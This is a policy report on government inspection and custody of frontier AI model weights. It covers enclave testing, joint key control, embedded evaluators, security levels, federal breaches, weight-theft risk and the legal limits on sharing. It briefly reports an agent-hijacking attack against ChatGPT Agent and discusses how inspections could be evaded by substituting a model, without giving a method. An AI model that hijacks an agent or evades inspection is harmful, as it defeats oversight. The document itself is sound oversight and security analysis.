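**Hosted testing** is the easiest to arrange and can find serious problems. In 2025 CAISI found two new security flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer for its user. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that CAISI combined them with a trick that hijacks the agent, and that the attack worked about half the time. Developers can also give testers more than the public version, as OpenAI did when it gave METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, access to GPT-5.6 Sol's raw written reasoning and a version of the model with fewer safeguards (METR, 2026). OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's public report, a condition that a government examiner should refuse.

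**A terminal on site** lets examiners work with the weights on hardware that has no outside connection. This suits open-ended research because examiners can change a test when they see something odd. But the developer has to trust the examiners with whatever they see, and the examiners would probably have to bring classified tests into a building where many engineers lack security clearances.

**Confidential computing** uses enclaves on the accelerators that run the model as well as on ordinary processors. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, notes that enclaves could in principle protect a model from its first training run onward, but that using them to run a finished model is easier.

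**Joint control** means that neither side can run a test alone. One way to do this is to encrypt the inspection copy with a key *K* and split the key between them. The developer holds a random number *A* of the same length as *K*, and the government holds *B* = *K* ⊕ *A*, where ⊕ compares two numbers bit by bit and gives 1 wherever they differ. Neither side can learn anything about *K* from its own number, but an attested enclave that receives both can compute *A* ⊕ *B* = *K* and decrypt the weights.

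Joint control stops officials from running unapproved tests, but it doesn't stop the developer from using the model elsewhere, because the developer still has its original weights. It also lets either side block an inspection, so an order compelling one would have to specify what happens if the developer withholds its half of the key. In September 2026 the company OPAQUE published its Weight Custody Manifest, a related open standard for locking weights to approved hardware, but the public demonstration used synthetic evidence instead of real chips, according to *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026).

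### The enclave pilots

In 2024 the nonprofit OpenMined ran a trial with Anthropic and Britain's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute). Both sides used public material as stand-ins: GPT-2, an old and very small model, and five rows from a set of biology questions. Anthropic could read the test code but not the questions, and the secure enclave running the test produced certificates showing that it had run only code both sides had approved, according to *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025).

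Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that agreeing on and running a test of GPT-2 took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on a call. Moving the files, running the test and returning the results took only 71 seconds. People spent the rest on review and approval, which would take much longer for a large test of a secret model. The examiner could also see GPT-2's architecture, and a frontier developer would be unlikely to accept that for its own model.

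A trial described in November 2026 used real confidential material. AVERI, a nonprofit that works on AI auditing, tested Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with unreleased prompts about weapons, cyberattacks and other hazards, and Singapore's AI safety institute ran its own set. Neither tester could see the weights, and Google DeepMind could not see the prompts or the model's responses, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*.

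That secrecy depended on some trust in Google. The engineers found it too hard to rewrite Gemini's code with only open-source parts, so AVERI accepted some code that it couldn't inspect. Outsiders also couldn't rebuild every layer of the software, and Google's own services signed and verified the attestation report. Google therefore owned the model and both supplied and vouched for the machine. An intelligence agency with classified questions would probably want someone else to take at least one of those roles.

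The model was small enough to run on a single chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. The weights of Kimi K3, the open model, take up 1.56 terabytes, so at least 20 such chips would be needed just to hold them, or fewer of the newer chips with more memory. An enclave that spans many chips needs encrypted links between the chips, and the 2024 team warned that the timing of messages between chips could leak information about a model.

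CAISI has begun to work on these methods. It partnered with OpenMined in March 2026, according to *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026). The work doesn't commit any developer to an inspection, because NIST expects it to inform voluntary standards.

### Source-code review rooms and TikTok

Courts have long handled a similar problem in patent and trade-secret cases, where one company's experts need to read a competitor's source code. The usual solution is an offline computer in a locked room at the office of the owner's lawyers. The experts can't copy files, but they can take notes and request printouts of limited passages. The owner may watch through a window to make sure nobody photographs the screen.

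A judge could adapt these rules for weights quite easily, but the computer would have to be a server powerful enough to run the model. The judge should also decide who keeps the records. In 2024 lawyers for *The New York Times*, which was suing OpenAI over copyright, searched OpenAI's training data on machines the company provided. They told the court that OpenAI's engineers had erased some of their results, though they didn't claim this was deliberate. OpenAI blamed a change the lawyers had requested. A signed log held by both sides would have made the dispute easier to settle.

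TikTok proposed a much larger review in 2022 to persuade the US government that its Chinese owner couldn't manipulate the app. Engineers from the American company Oracle would inspect the source code at a dedicated center, then build the app from that code themselves and send it to the app stores, so that users would get the version Oracle had inspected.

TikTok opened a center in Maryland, but the government rejected the overall plan. The Justice Department later told a court that the code had two billion lines and that Oracle had estimated reviewing it would take three years. An AI model's code is far shorter, but reviewers can't read its weights.

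### What the embedded evaluators can see

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside the two companies with access similar to an employee's. This is the closest developers have come to accepting on-site inspectors, although the evaluators are private organizations that the companies chose.

Anthropic started first, giving six METR employees company hardware, office space and access to internal systems, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They had no access to customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. A weights file shows the size and arrangement of its arrays, which reveal much of the architecture, so METR's access probably doesn't include the file itself.

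On November 5, METR published its first assessment under this arrangement, which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, though METR could share its main conclusions and disclose that the redactions mattered. The evaluators saw the redacted evidence themselves, so the arrangement might work better for a government agency than for the public. The agency would need to settle in advance which other officials its inspectors could share such evidence with.

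On November 16 OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as offering access to "model checkpoints, source code, training and evaluation data" as each assessment requires. A checkpoint is a saved version of the weights, but access to one may only mean permission to run it. Goodfire's researchers will analyze the models' internals, so at least one outside group should get much more than ordinary hosted access.

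Critics say these terms fall short of the September promise. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo to protect its intellectual property and chooses which employees Apollo may interview. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but notes that none of the projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. I think that criticism is right. A short project on an agreed subject can be useful research, but an inspector must be able to examine things the company would rather keep private.

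Developers reasonably worry that an evaluator could take secrets to a rival. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* describes one proposal to have company staff watch evaluators as they work and another to bar evaluators from working at two developers at once. Financial ties between evaluators and developers are another problem. Anthropic pays Accenture, one of its evaluators, and the two already run a joint business group, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) suggests using federally funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, to check the government's own frontier-model assessments. These centers might also make good inspectors, because they already have secure facilities and don't depend on developers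 for money.

### How an inspection could go wrong

Research published in 2025 and 2026 showed that someone with physical access to a server can defeat some enclave hardware. If the enclave is in the developer's building, the weights are no more exposed, because the developer already has them. But the developer might read the government's tests or forge attestation reports. Officials could reduce this risk by guarding the server during the inspection or using a neutral data center.

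A developer could also present a different model from the one it deploys. The hash identifies the file the examiners tested, which they then need to compare with the file that serves customers. They could pick production servers at random and hash the weights loaded on them, or require those servers to produce attestation reports too. According to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), Microsoft already offers a service whose public attestation policy lists the approved versions of the model, the software that runs it and the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions). The policy has to cover all three because the same weights can behave differently with new instructions.

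A center overseen by British intelligence spent years reviewing source code from Huawei, the Chinese telecom company, but the center's oversight board reported in 2018 that reviewers couldn't confirm that the code they had read matched the software in British phone networks. Inspectors of AI weights could face the same problem. Developers update models often, so even if a hash shows that the inspected weights match the deployed ones, that result may soon be out of date.

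### Which of the government's purposes it serves

Inspection is most useful for safety testing, including trying to remove a model's safeguards and looking for signs of tampering. It can also show how well a developer protects its weights from foreign spies.

Inspection doesn't meet the military's need to run a model on a closed network without the developer's approval. An enclave that shuts down after the agreed tests is designed to prevent such use.

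Inspecting weights on the developer's own systems doesn't preserve evidence either. If the developer later deletes the version that examiners tested, the examiners could use their hash to detect a substitute but not to recover the original.

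## How safe a government-held copy would be

When an inspection isn't enough, an agency needs its own copy of the weights. The safety of that copy depends mostly on where the agency keeps it and how the agency uses it. An encrypted drive in a vault is hard to steal, but a thief would have many more chances to steal a copy that thousands of officials query every day and that has backups and retrained versions.

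### From delivery to destruction

Frontier weights fit on a drive, so a courier could deliver them. The developer would encrypt the file and send the key separately. The agency would then decrypt the file and compare its hash with the developer's.

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) proposes stricter security for the most sensitive models. The draft keeps weights in isolated "weight enclaves" and physically limits how fast data can leave them. Larger transfers must go on encrypted media. If a network link connects two buildings, the data passes through two encryption devices from different suppliers, so a flaw in one device doesn't expose it.

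The speed limit is useful because weights are so large. At one megabit per second, a 1.56-terabyte file like Kimi K3's would take about 144 days to leave the enclave, but the same connection could carry a great deal of text. The limit would not stop someone from carrying the weights out on a drive.

Whoever holds the decryption key controls the copy. An agency could divide the key between two officials, or keep it in a hardware module that uses the key without revealing it. For its highest security level, RAND recommends no spare key or recovery route. That would frighten most organizations, since losing the key means losing the data. But an agency that lost its key could get another copy from the developer, unless it had taken exclusive control of the weights.

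Encryption protects stored weights well, but the chips have to decrypt them to run the model. According to Thiergart and colleagues, memory isolation on Nvidia's Blackwell chips depends on a separate processor, and chipmakers' security claims exclude attackers who can physically tamper with the hardware. An agency can limit physical access with guards and locked server racks, but it still has to let administrators maintain the machines and install software updates.

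Holding one copy also leads to others, because administrators make backups and engineers who retrain a model produce another set of weights with most of the original's abilities. RAND lists extra, less secure copies as one way a thief could get a model. One of its examples is a stolen laptop on which a Department of Veterans Affairs employee had kept records on 17.5 million people.

An agency can destroy an encrypted copy by destroying every copy of its key. The NSA requires classified solid-state drives to be reduced to particles of about two millimeters. Neither method works on a drive that nobody has kept track of. In August 2024 the Justice Department's inspector general reported that the FBI didn't always track drives it had removed from its computers, including some that had held classified information. One pallet of discarded equipment had sat in a shared facility for almost two years.

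### Which rules would apply

No public rule appears to govern how federal agencies handle a frontier model's weights. The storage standards in the rescinded AI Diffusion Rule applied only to companies receiving exports. In 2024 the NSA and allied agencies advised organizations to isolate their weight storage, but this advice is not binding. The unpublished framework under Executive Order 14409 might contain handling rules. If it does not, agencies would have to rely on general rules for federal systems.

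The Federal Information Security Modernization Act requires agencies to protect unclassified systems according to the harm that a loss would cause. Officials rate each system low, moderate or high impact and choose security controls from a NIST catalog. Cloud services go through a related approval program, FedRAMP. Because agencies rate their own systems, officials who thought of weights as ordinary vendor software might put them on a moderate-impact system.

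Classified systems have stricter controls, under the instruction CNSSI 1253, and use NSA-approved encryption. Rooms for the most sensitive intelligence must also meet ICD 705, a directive that covers construction, alarms, entry and stray electronic signals. The government's copy of a private developer's weights would get these protections only if officials classified it or chose to keep it on a classified network.

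Evidence systems are usually unclassified. Investigators add chain-of-custody records to show that nobody has altered a file, which helps prove a case but is much less useful for keeping out a foreign intelligence service that only wants to read the file.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND sorts attackers into five groups by their resources and defines a security level (SL) for each:

- **SL1** should stop amateurs. It requires ordinary access controls and basic encryption.
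- **SL2** should stop professional hackers who make a moderate or untargeted effort. The organization keeps weights only on servers and monitors every copy.
- **SL3** should stop criminal syndicates and insiders. Few people can reach the weights, and they have to use software that makes copying difficult.
- **SL4** should stop most standard operations by leading intelligence agencies and state-sponsored groups, some of which can run more than 100 a year. It adds isolated storage and hardware limits on output.
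- **SL5** could plausibly stop most of the top-priority operations of the most capable states. Except when the model is in production use, its weights stay on a completely disconnected network.

RAND interviewed 32 experts, who largely agreed about the lower security levels and disagreed sharply about the higher ones. Some thought the Security Level 3 (SL3) measures were enough against any attacker, while others said no system could seriously hinder the most capable ones.

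RAND's benchmarks include some government standards, but meeting one of those standards does not by itself show that an agency has reached the corresponding security level. SL4 includes compliance with FedRAMP High, and SL5 includes protection equivalent to that for Top Secret intelligence, but each is only one of many benchmarks for its level. SL4 also calls for four independent layers of security, and SL5 for eight. The estimates below apply RAND's benchmarks to typical government systems, which RAND itself has not rated.

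| Where the copy is | Plausible level | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary unclassified network | SL2 | Internet connections, with many users and suppliers |
| FedRAMP High cloud with tightly restricted access | SL3 | No isolated weight storage or hardware limits on output |
| Evidence system | SL2, perhaps SL3 on an offline machine | Several copies, in the hands of people who aren't trained to stop spies |
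| Secret-level network | SL3, or SL4 with controls designed for weights | A large number of cleared users |
| Top Secret facility | SL4 | Insiders, and chips with security gaps |

RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5. Thiergart and colleagues want developers to be able to reach it by 2028 or 2029, and some of their requirements, such as buildings and chip designs, take years to prepare. If the government demanded a copy now, classifying it Top Secret would not be enough to secure it at SL5.

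### Break-ins from outside

Foreign spies and criminals have repeatedly broken into federal systems. In several of the largest cases they got in through a contractor or supplier.

| Incident | How they got in | How long they had | What they got |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office of Personnel Management (OPM), found 2015 | A contractor's stolen login | About 11 months | Background-check records on 21.5 million people; 5.6 million people's fingerprints |
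| SolarWinds, 2020 | Malicious code in a supplier's software update | About nine months | Emails and files from some of the nine agencies affected |
| Officials' Microsoft email, 2023 | Logins forged with a stolen Microsoft key | At least six weeks | About 60,000 State Department emails, among others |
| Treasury, late 2024 | A key stolen from BeyondTrust, a remote-support supplier | Not clear | Reportedly more than 3,000 unclassified files |
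| Federal courts' filing system, 2025 | Reportedly, flaws known since a breach in 2020 | Not public | Reportedly sealed case files; scale not public |
| Pentagon personnel database, 2026 | A flaw in a file-sharing system | October 2025 to July 2026 | Access to personal data on about 3 million people |
| CIA and other agencies' open-source intelligence system, 2026 | Not public | Not public | Exposure of unclassified information |
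| Air Force Cloud One, 2026 | A software flaw | Not known | Not established |

The OPM and SolarWinds breaches involved different failures. OPM hadn't required a second proof of identity, such as a smart card, on important systems. In 2014 it also expelled one intruder but missed another who had logged in with the contractor's credentials. Agencies hit through SolarWinds had installed what looked like a legitimate update from a trusted company. US officials blamed Russia's foreign intelligence service for SolarWinds and Chinese hackers for the OPM, Microsoft and Treasury intrusions.

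In the 2023 case, a federal review board concluded that Microsoft could have prevented the theft and that the company still didn't know how the hackers had obtained its key. The State Department noticed the intrusion in logs it paid extra for. An agency that kept weights with a cloud company would also depend on that company's security, whatever security measures the agency took itself.

Several more incidents followed in 2026. The Pentagon said that a small number of unauthorized users had accessed its personnel data and that it had no sign of misuse (MeriTalk, *Pentagon Database Breach Exposes Personal Information of More Than 3 Million*, 2026). In September the criminal group ShinyHunters claimed to have stolen FBI employees' data, which showed which analysts worked on China, Russia and electronic surveillance (DiMolfetta, *Stolen FBI data reveals employees’ roles in intelligence and surveillance*,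 2026).

In November hackers got into an unclassified system that the CIA and at least two other intelligence agencies used to analyze public information. Officials believe the hackers used Artex, an AI hacking tool released in July, according to WPXI's *Hackers breach CIA’s unclassified computer system* (2026). According to IBTimes UK's *CIA and US Spy Chiefs Hit by Data Breach*, the FBI was also investigating an apparent hack of its national crime database, and some Agriculture Department systems were down or had been breached. *US Treasury hit with cyberattack hours after CIA breach* (Ancell, 2026) reports an attack on the Treasury as well, though officials denied that the incidents were part of a wider campaign.

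The 2026 intrusion most relevant to model weights may be the breach of Cloud One, the Air Force's main cloud platform. Stone and Satter (2026) reported it on November 27 in *Hackers breach US Air Force flagship Cloud One computing platform*. The Air Force had discovered the breach in October while preparing an upgrade. TechRadar's *US Air Force cloud computing platform reportedly hacked in worrying cyberattack* reports that the attackers reached a control plane, the software that manages the rest of the platform. Someone with enough control over such software might be able to copy a stored file or grant themselves access to it. Investigators haven't established whether these attackers stole anything.

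Most of these incidents are weak evidence of how safe a copy would be on a network with no outside connection. Personnel systems have to share data with many offices, and email has to reach the outside world. Stealing a database of Social Security numbers doesn't show that a thief could enter a guarded building and remove a terabyte of weights. But stolen personnel files may make that theft easier, because they can help a spy decide whom to approach, and RAND lists bribery and extortion among the ways to steal a model.

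Outsiders can get into an offline network too. In 2008 malicious software on a flash drive spread through classified and unclassified US military networks, and the cleanup took the Pentagon about 14 months. That attack got code into a classified network, which is easier than getting a very large file out.

### The leaked hacking tools

The closest precedents for stolen weights are the government's own hacking tools, which were secret, small enough to copy, and usable by anyone who got them.

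In August 2016 an anonymous group called the Shadow Brokers began publishing tools it had obtained from the NSA. In April 2017 it released one of them, EternalBlue, which exploited a flaw in Windows. North Korean hackers used EternalBlue in the WannaCry attack the next month, and Russian military hackers used it in NotPetya in June. According to RAND, WannaCry infected 200,000 computers in 150 countries, and NotPetya cost an estimated $10 billion or more.

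The government has never publicly explained how the Shadow Brokers got the tools. Some of the files dated from 2013, so the NSA may have lost them about three years before the group published them. Investigators found that Harold Martin, a contractor, had taken classified material home for roughly two decades, and that Nghia Pho, an NSA employee, had also taken some home. Prosecutors didn't charge either man with supplying the Shadow Brokers. It is therefore not publicly established whether an insider stole the tools or an outsider broke in.

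The cause of the CIA's loss is much clearer. Joshua Schulte, a CIA software engineer, copied the agency's hacking tools in April 2016 and gave them to WikiLeaks, which began publishing them as "Vault 7" in March 2017. Prosecutors showed that he had taken them from backup files. A judge sentenced him to 40 years in prison in 2024 for the leak and other crimes.

An internal CIA task force estimated in October 2017 that Schulte had taken between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes of data. Kimi K3, at 1.56 terabytes, falls well within that range. The task force found that employees had shared administrator passwords, that the agency had no effective controls on removable drives, and that users could reach old data indefinitely. It blamed a culture that put building tools ahead of protecting them.

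The CIA didn't know about the theft until WikiLeaks published the material almost a year later. The task force admitted that if a foreign state had obtained the tools and not published them, the agency "might still be unaware of the loss". A developer whose weights were stored on a similar network would have no logs of its own to check, so it would learn of a theft only if officials noticed and told it.

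The comparison with hacking tools is imperfect, and some of the differences make weights easier to protect. Hackers have to send a tool to an enemy's computer to use it, and the enemy may capture it there. The security company Symantec found that a Chinese group had been using versions of NSA tools before the Shadow Brokers published them. An agency can use a model without sending its weights to anyone. A thief also needs expensive chips to run a frontier model, whereas EternalBlue ran on ordinary computers.

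Software companies can repair the flaw that a hacking tool exploits, but no update can disable a stolen model. Microsoft had fixed the flaw behind EternalBlue a month before the tool leaked, although many users hadn't installed the update.

The leaks are good evidence that secrecy and guarded buildings don't reliably stop an insider with authorized access. They are weaker evidence about a system designed to stop insiders, with few users, no removable drives and limits on output, because the CIA's network had almost none of those protections.

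### Where the government could improve security

Nobody publishes how often foreign spies try and fail to enter classified networks, so the share of attempts that succeed can't be calculated from the known breaches. Those breaches may also be an undercount, since RAND's national security experts said that most major state operations they knew about had never become public. Likewise, an AI developer with no publicly reported thefts may have good security, or it may not have discovered a theft.

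A well-run classified facility has security advantages over a developer's offices. It has no internet connection, its staff have passed government background checks, and armed guards can keep strangers away. A developer has to serve customers over the internet and let researchers experiment quickly. In *Security*, a talk on data center and weight security, Lisa Thiergart said that developers sometimes still kept weights on researchers' own hardware and laptops. For such a developer's weights, a Top Secret facility would probably be considerably safer.

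Moving the weights there would help only if the developer gave up its own copies. Helping the developer protect those copies would be less drastic. According to the Congressional Research Service, National Security Presidential Memorandum-11 already assigns that work to the Defense and Energy secretaries, the Director of National Intelligence and the head of the NSA.

Developers probably need some of that help. RAND expected SL5 to require assistance from the national security community, and *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests that companies may need to consult national intelligence and security agencies at both SL4 and SL5. Thiergart and colleagues are most doubtful about companies' ability to vet staff. A company can interview an applicant's references but can't search intelligence files for contacts with a foreign spy. They suggest that classified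 contracts, information sharing or new legal authority might solve this problem.

Help might achieve little without a way to check the results. A separate RAND study of security rules in the nuclear, chemical and health care industries found that clear requirements, verification, enforcement and capable institutions were essential. Officials could inspect a data center's defenses and try to break through them without taking the weights. But they would learn a lot about how to steal the model, so their agency would have to guard the findings almost as carefully as a copy.

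### What a second copy adds to the risk

Suppose there is a 10% chance that someone steals the developer's copy over the next three years, and a 5% chance that someone steals the government's. Both numbers are invented. If the two risks are independent, the chance that neither copy gets out is:

0.90 × 0.95 = 0.855

The chance that at least one copy leaks is therefore 14.5%. Although the government's copy is half as likely to leak as the developer's, adding it increases the total risk by almost half, because a thief needs only one copy.

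| Hypothetical arrangement | Developer's risk | Government's risk | Chance of at least one theft |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No government copy | 10% | – | 10% |
| Copy in an excellent classified facility | 10% | 1% | 10.9% |
| Copy on a weaker classified system | 10% | 5% | 14.5% |
| Copy on an unclassified system | 10% | 10% | 19% |
| Government helps the developer, takes no copy | 6% | – | 6% |
| Government helps the developer and takes a copy | 6% | 5% | 10.7% |
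| Exclusive control, with every other copy gone | – | 5% | 5% |

The risks might not be independent. If the government and the developer used the same chips, one hidden flaw could expose both copies, and many of the thefts would then happen together. If each copy's individual risk stayed the same, that overlap would make the chance of at least one theft lower than the table shows. In the extreme case, where anyone able to steal the government's copy could also steal the developer's, the second copy would add nothing to the 10% risk.

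A 1% chance of losing the weights during delivery, however, would raise the total from 14.5% to about 15.4%. If a government copy has a 5% chance of leaking each year, the chance that it leaks within five years is almost 23%. An old model is worth less to a thief, but an agency still has little reason to accept the risk of keeping a copy it no longer needs.

If the government's own copy carried a 5% risk, the government would have to help cut the developer's risk from 10% to about 5.3% to keep the total risk at 10%. If it could provide the same help without taking a copy, the total would be about 5.3%.

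## Who else could reach a government-held copy

An agency that has a copy of a model's weights can lawfully share it with people the developer never agreed to deal with. The rules depend partly on how the agency got the weights. They protect fairly well against public release but much less well against sharing within the government, and officials often have no duty to tell the developer.

No general law limits which of the agency's employees can use an unclassified copy. The contract or order and the agency's security rules determine who can use it. The agency's inspector general can also demand the agency's records without notifying the developer.

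### The confidentiality clause in section 705(d)

If officials obtained weights under section 705 of the Defense Production Act, the developer could ask them to keep the weights confidential without having to prove that they were secret or valuable. Under the text in the U.S. Code, officials then couldn't publish or disclose the weights unless the President determined that withholding them was "contrary to the interest of the national defense". Willfully violating this restriction carries the same penalties as defying a section 705 demand.

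The President can override this protection without a hearing or warning the developer. If his delegation of section 705 to the Commerce Department includes the override, an official there could make the decision. The clause also covers only information obtained "under this section", so it wouldn't protect weights that the Pentagon bought through a Title I order or that a developer shared voluntarily.

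The statute doesn't settle whether giving the weights to another agency counts as disclosing them. Until 1992, a paragraph in the same subsection barred disclosure of data held by the Office of Price Stabilization, a Korean War agency, "either to the public or to another Federal agency". Officials could argue that Congress explicitly forbade sharing between agencies only for that office, so the general ban on disclosure doesn't cover it. The developer could answer that the paragraph treated sharing with another agency as a form of disclosure, so the general ban does cover it. The developer's reading is at least as good as the officials'.

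### The Trade Secrets Act

The Trade Secrets Act, 18 U.S.C. 1905, applies regardless of how an agency got the weights. Federal employees commit a crime if they disclose, "to any extent not authorized by law", trade secrets they learn through their work. An offender can go to prison for up to a year and must be removed from their job.

The exception for disclosures "authorized by law" matters because many statutes and regulations authorize sharing. In *Chrysler Corp. v. Brown* (1979), the Supreme Court held that a regulation can provide this authorization only if Congress gave the agency power to issue it and the agency followed the required procedures. A rule about how an agency manages its own files does not qualify.

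The Court also held that a company can't sue under the Trade Secrets Act, though it can ask a judge under the Administrative Procedure Act to block an unlawful disclosure. This helps a developer only if it learns of the planned disclosure in time. The Trade Secrets Act generally doesn't cover contractors' employees, so an agency has to bind them by contract.

### Other agencies

The Paperwork Reduction Act, at 44 U.S.C. 3510, lets agencies exchange information they have collected unless another law forbids it. The penalties for unlawful disclosure then apply to the receiving agency's staff too. But the provision generally concerns questions put to ten or more people, so it probably wouldn't authorize sharing weights obtained from one developer.

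The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) directs that AI systems customized for national security work "shall be made available across the national security enterprise", where possible. That term covers the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and any other agency with a national security role. The directive would apply to a model that the Pentagon had retrained for its own use.

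The memorandum also gave officials 120 days, until October 3, 2026, to start "joint AI data and model exchanges" accessible from several secure networks. It doesn't specify whether an exchange would distribute copies of weights or only connect users to a model running in one place. It also doesn't require anyone to notify developers.

The memorandum can't cancel a contract's limits on sharing, because officials must still follow existing law. But it directs agencies to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. A developer that insisted on keeping its model within one agency might worry that officials would hold that insistence against it.

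### The order against information silos

President Trump's March 2025 order *Stopping Waste, Fraud, and Abuse by Eliminating Information Silos* (Trump, 2025) directs agency heads to give designated officials "full and prompt access" to all unclassified agency records, data and software systems. It also authorizes agencies to share and combine their unclassified records, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025).

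A weights file on an unclassified server is data, and arguably part of a software system. But an official checking whether an agency overpaid for a model would need the invoices rather than the model. Officials might instead say they want to run the model on payment records to look for fraud. The order's wording leaves some room for that argument, although hosted access would work just as well.

The order doesn't cover classified systems, so weights would be safer from it on a classified network. A developer could also cite *Chrysler* to argue that an executive order without a statute behind it doesn't authorize disclosure of trade secrets. That argument would weaken if Congress passed H.R. 6749 (2025), a House bill to write the order into law.

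Agencies may also help outsiders use frontier models. Executive Order 14409 directs the Department of Homeland Security to facilitate access to cybersecurity tools for state and local authorities and for critical infrastructure such as rural hospitals and community banks. Under the Federal Register text, those tools can include covered frontier models "where appropriate". The provision does not call for giving hospitals the weights, and few hospitals could run them.

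### What contractors may receive

When an agency buys weights, the contract's data rights determine whether it can pass them to another company. The Pentagon's procurement rules use four main categories for products that aren't sold commercially:

| Rights | Usual reason | Use within the government | Release to another contractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited | The government paid for all the development | Any | For any purpose, including commercial products |
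| Government purpose | The government and the company shared the cost | Any | For government work only; normally becomes unlimited after five years |
| Limited | Technical data from privately funded development | Any agency | In a few cases, such as emergency repairs |
| Restricted | Privately funded software | One computer at a time; an agency that transfers the software must destroy its own copies and tell the company | For certain services, such as fixing defects |

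Civilian agencies use similar categories, but their standard rules don't include government purpose rights.

A developer that paid for its own training would want restricted rights, so it would have to persuade officials that weights are software. The Pentagon's definition of software excludes databases. If weights counted as a database, the developer might get only limited rights, and any agency could then use the file without telling the developer.

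The Pentagon normally buys commercial software under the license the seller offers other customers. A developer that sells only hosted access has no standard license for a copy of its weights, so it would have to negotiate one. The developer also has to mark what it delivers, because officials can presume that the government has unlimited rights in unmarked noncommercial software.

### From delivery to a second contractor

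Suppose the Air Force buys a copy of a developer's weights for use on a closed network and later wants another company to build a maintenance-planning tool around the model.

1. **Delivery.** The developer claims restricted rights in its offer and marks the drive and the file. A frontier model may run on several servers at once, so the contract has to adapt the "one computer" rule.

2. **Retraining.** The Air Force pays the developer to retrain the model on aircraft repair records. If this produces a separate file of adjustments, the government can get unlimited rights in that file and keep restricted rights in the original. If it changes the original weights throughout, nobody can separate the publicly funded part, and the government may get government purpose rights in the whole retrained model.

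3. **Choosing the second contractor.** Under restricted rights, the Air Force could let a service contractor connect the model to other software, but it would have to notify the developer. It couldn't hand over the weights as the basis for a new product. Under government purpose rights, it could do so as long as the product was for government work.

4. **Handover.** The second contractor signs a nondisclosure agreement, or its own contract contains equivalent limits. The standard agreement lets the developer sue the contractor directly for misuse. But the Air Force doesn't have to announce a release under government purpose rights, so the developer may not know whom to sue.

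5. **Five years later.** Unless the parties negotiated a different period, the government's rights become unlimited. It could then let the second contractor sell the retrained model commercially, though the model would be old by then.

The second contractor might also be a rival AI developer. A ban on commercial use would stop it from selling the model, but its engineers would still have seen how a competitor's model was built.

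### Congress and the courts

A congressional committee can request or subpoena an agency's records. The agency can't withhold them from Congress on the basis of the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which gives the public access to agency records. In *Exxon v. FTC* (1978), the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. held that an agency could give committees a company's trade secrets, and presumed that the committees would handle them responsibly. An individual member without a committee's backing has a much weaker claim to the records. The President might assert executive privilege to withhold records.

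No general law requires an agency to warn the developer about a congressional committee's request. A committee would normally want test results or contracts, since few of its staff could use the weights. If a committee did get the weights, the Constitution would protect a member who disclosed secret material in a speech or hearing.

Courts can reach an agency's copy in lawsuits between private parties. Authors suing a developer for copyright infringement, for example, might subpoena an agency for an old version of the model that the developer had deleted. Federal agencies have rules requiring employees to get approval before they answer such subpoenas, and a judge can limit access to protect trade secrets. As a party to the case, the developer would normally learn of the subpoena. In a case between two other companies, the developer might have to rely on the agency to notify it.

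### Public records requests

Almost anyone can file a FOIA request, but it is a poor way to obtain weights. The weights might not even count as an agency record. In *Gilmore v. Department of Energy* (1998), a federal judge in California held that a contractor's videoconferencing software didn't qualify, partly because it revealed nothing about how the agency worked.

If the weights did qualify, exemption 1 would protect them provided officials had properly classified them. Otherwise the agency could use exemption 4, which covers trade secrets and confidential commercial information obtained from outside the government.

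The Supreme Court made exemption 4 easier to use in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), after a South Dakota newspaper requested data on how much individual stores received in food stamps. Lower courts had often required proof that disclosure would cause substantial competitive harm. The Court held that commercial information is confidential at least when its owner customarily keeps it private and the government received it with an assurance of privacy. It didn't decide whether the assurance is necessary, so a developer would be safer getting one in writing.

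Under a 1987 executive order, an agency that might release a company's confidential information generally has to notify the company first and let it object. The agency doesn't have to notify the company if it decides to refuse the request for the information.

*Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* (Hickok, 2026) argues that Executive Order 14409 leaves the public unable to request the government's benchmarks or results and gives GAO no role. Hickok is probably right about the practical effect, because the benchmarking process is classified. But the order doesn't repeal FOIA or GAO's separate legal right to agency records. An agency's own unclassified test results may be easier to obtain than the weights because they didn't come from the developer, so FOIA's exemption 4 fits them less well.

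### Transfers to allied governments

The United States shares intelligence most closely with its Five Eyes partners: Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The partnership grew out of a 1946 agreement between the United States and Britain on intercepting foreign communications. That agreement covers methods and techniques as well as intercepted material. A model the NSA had retrained to translate intercepts might count as a technique, but the agreement doesn't override an American company's contract or property rights. Later arrangements are partly secret, so outsiders can't rule out broader terms.

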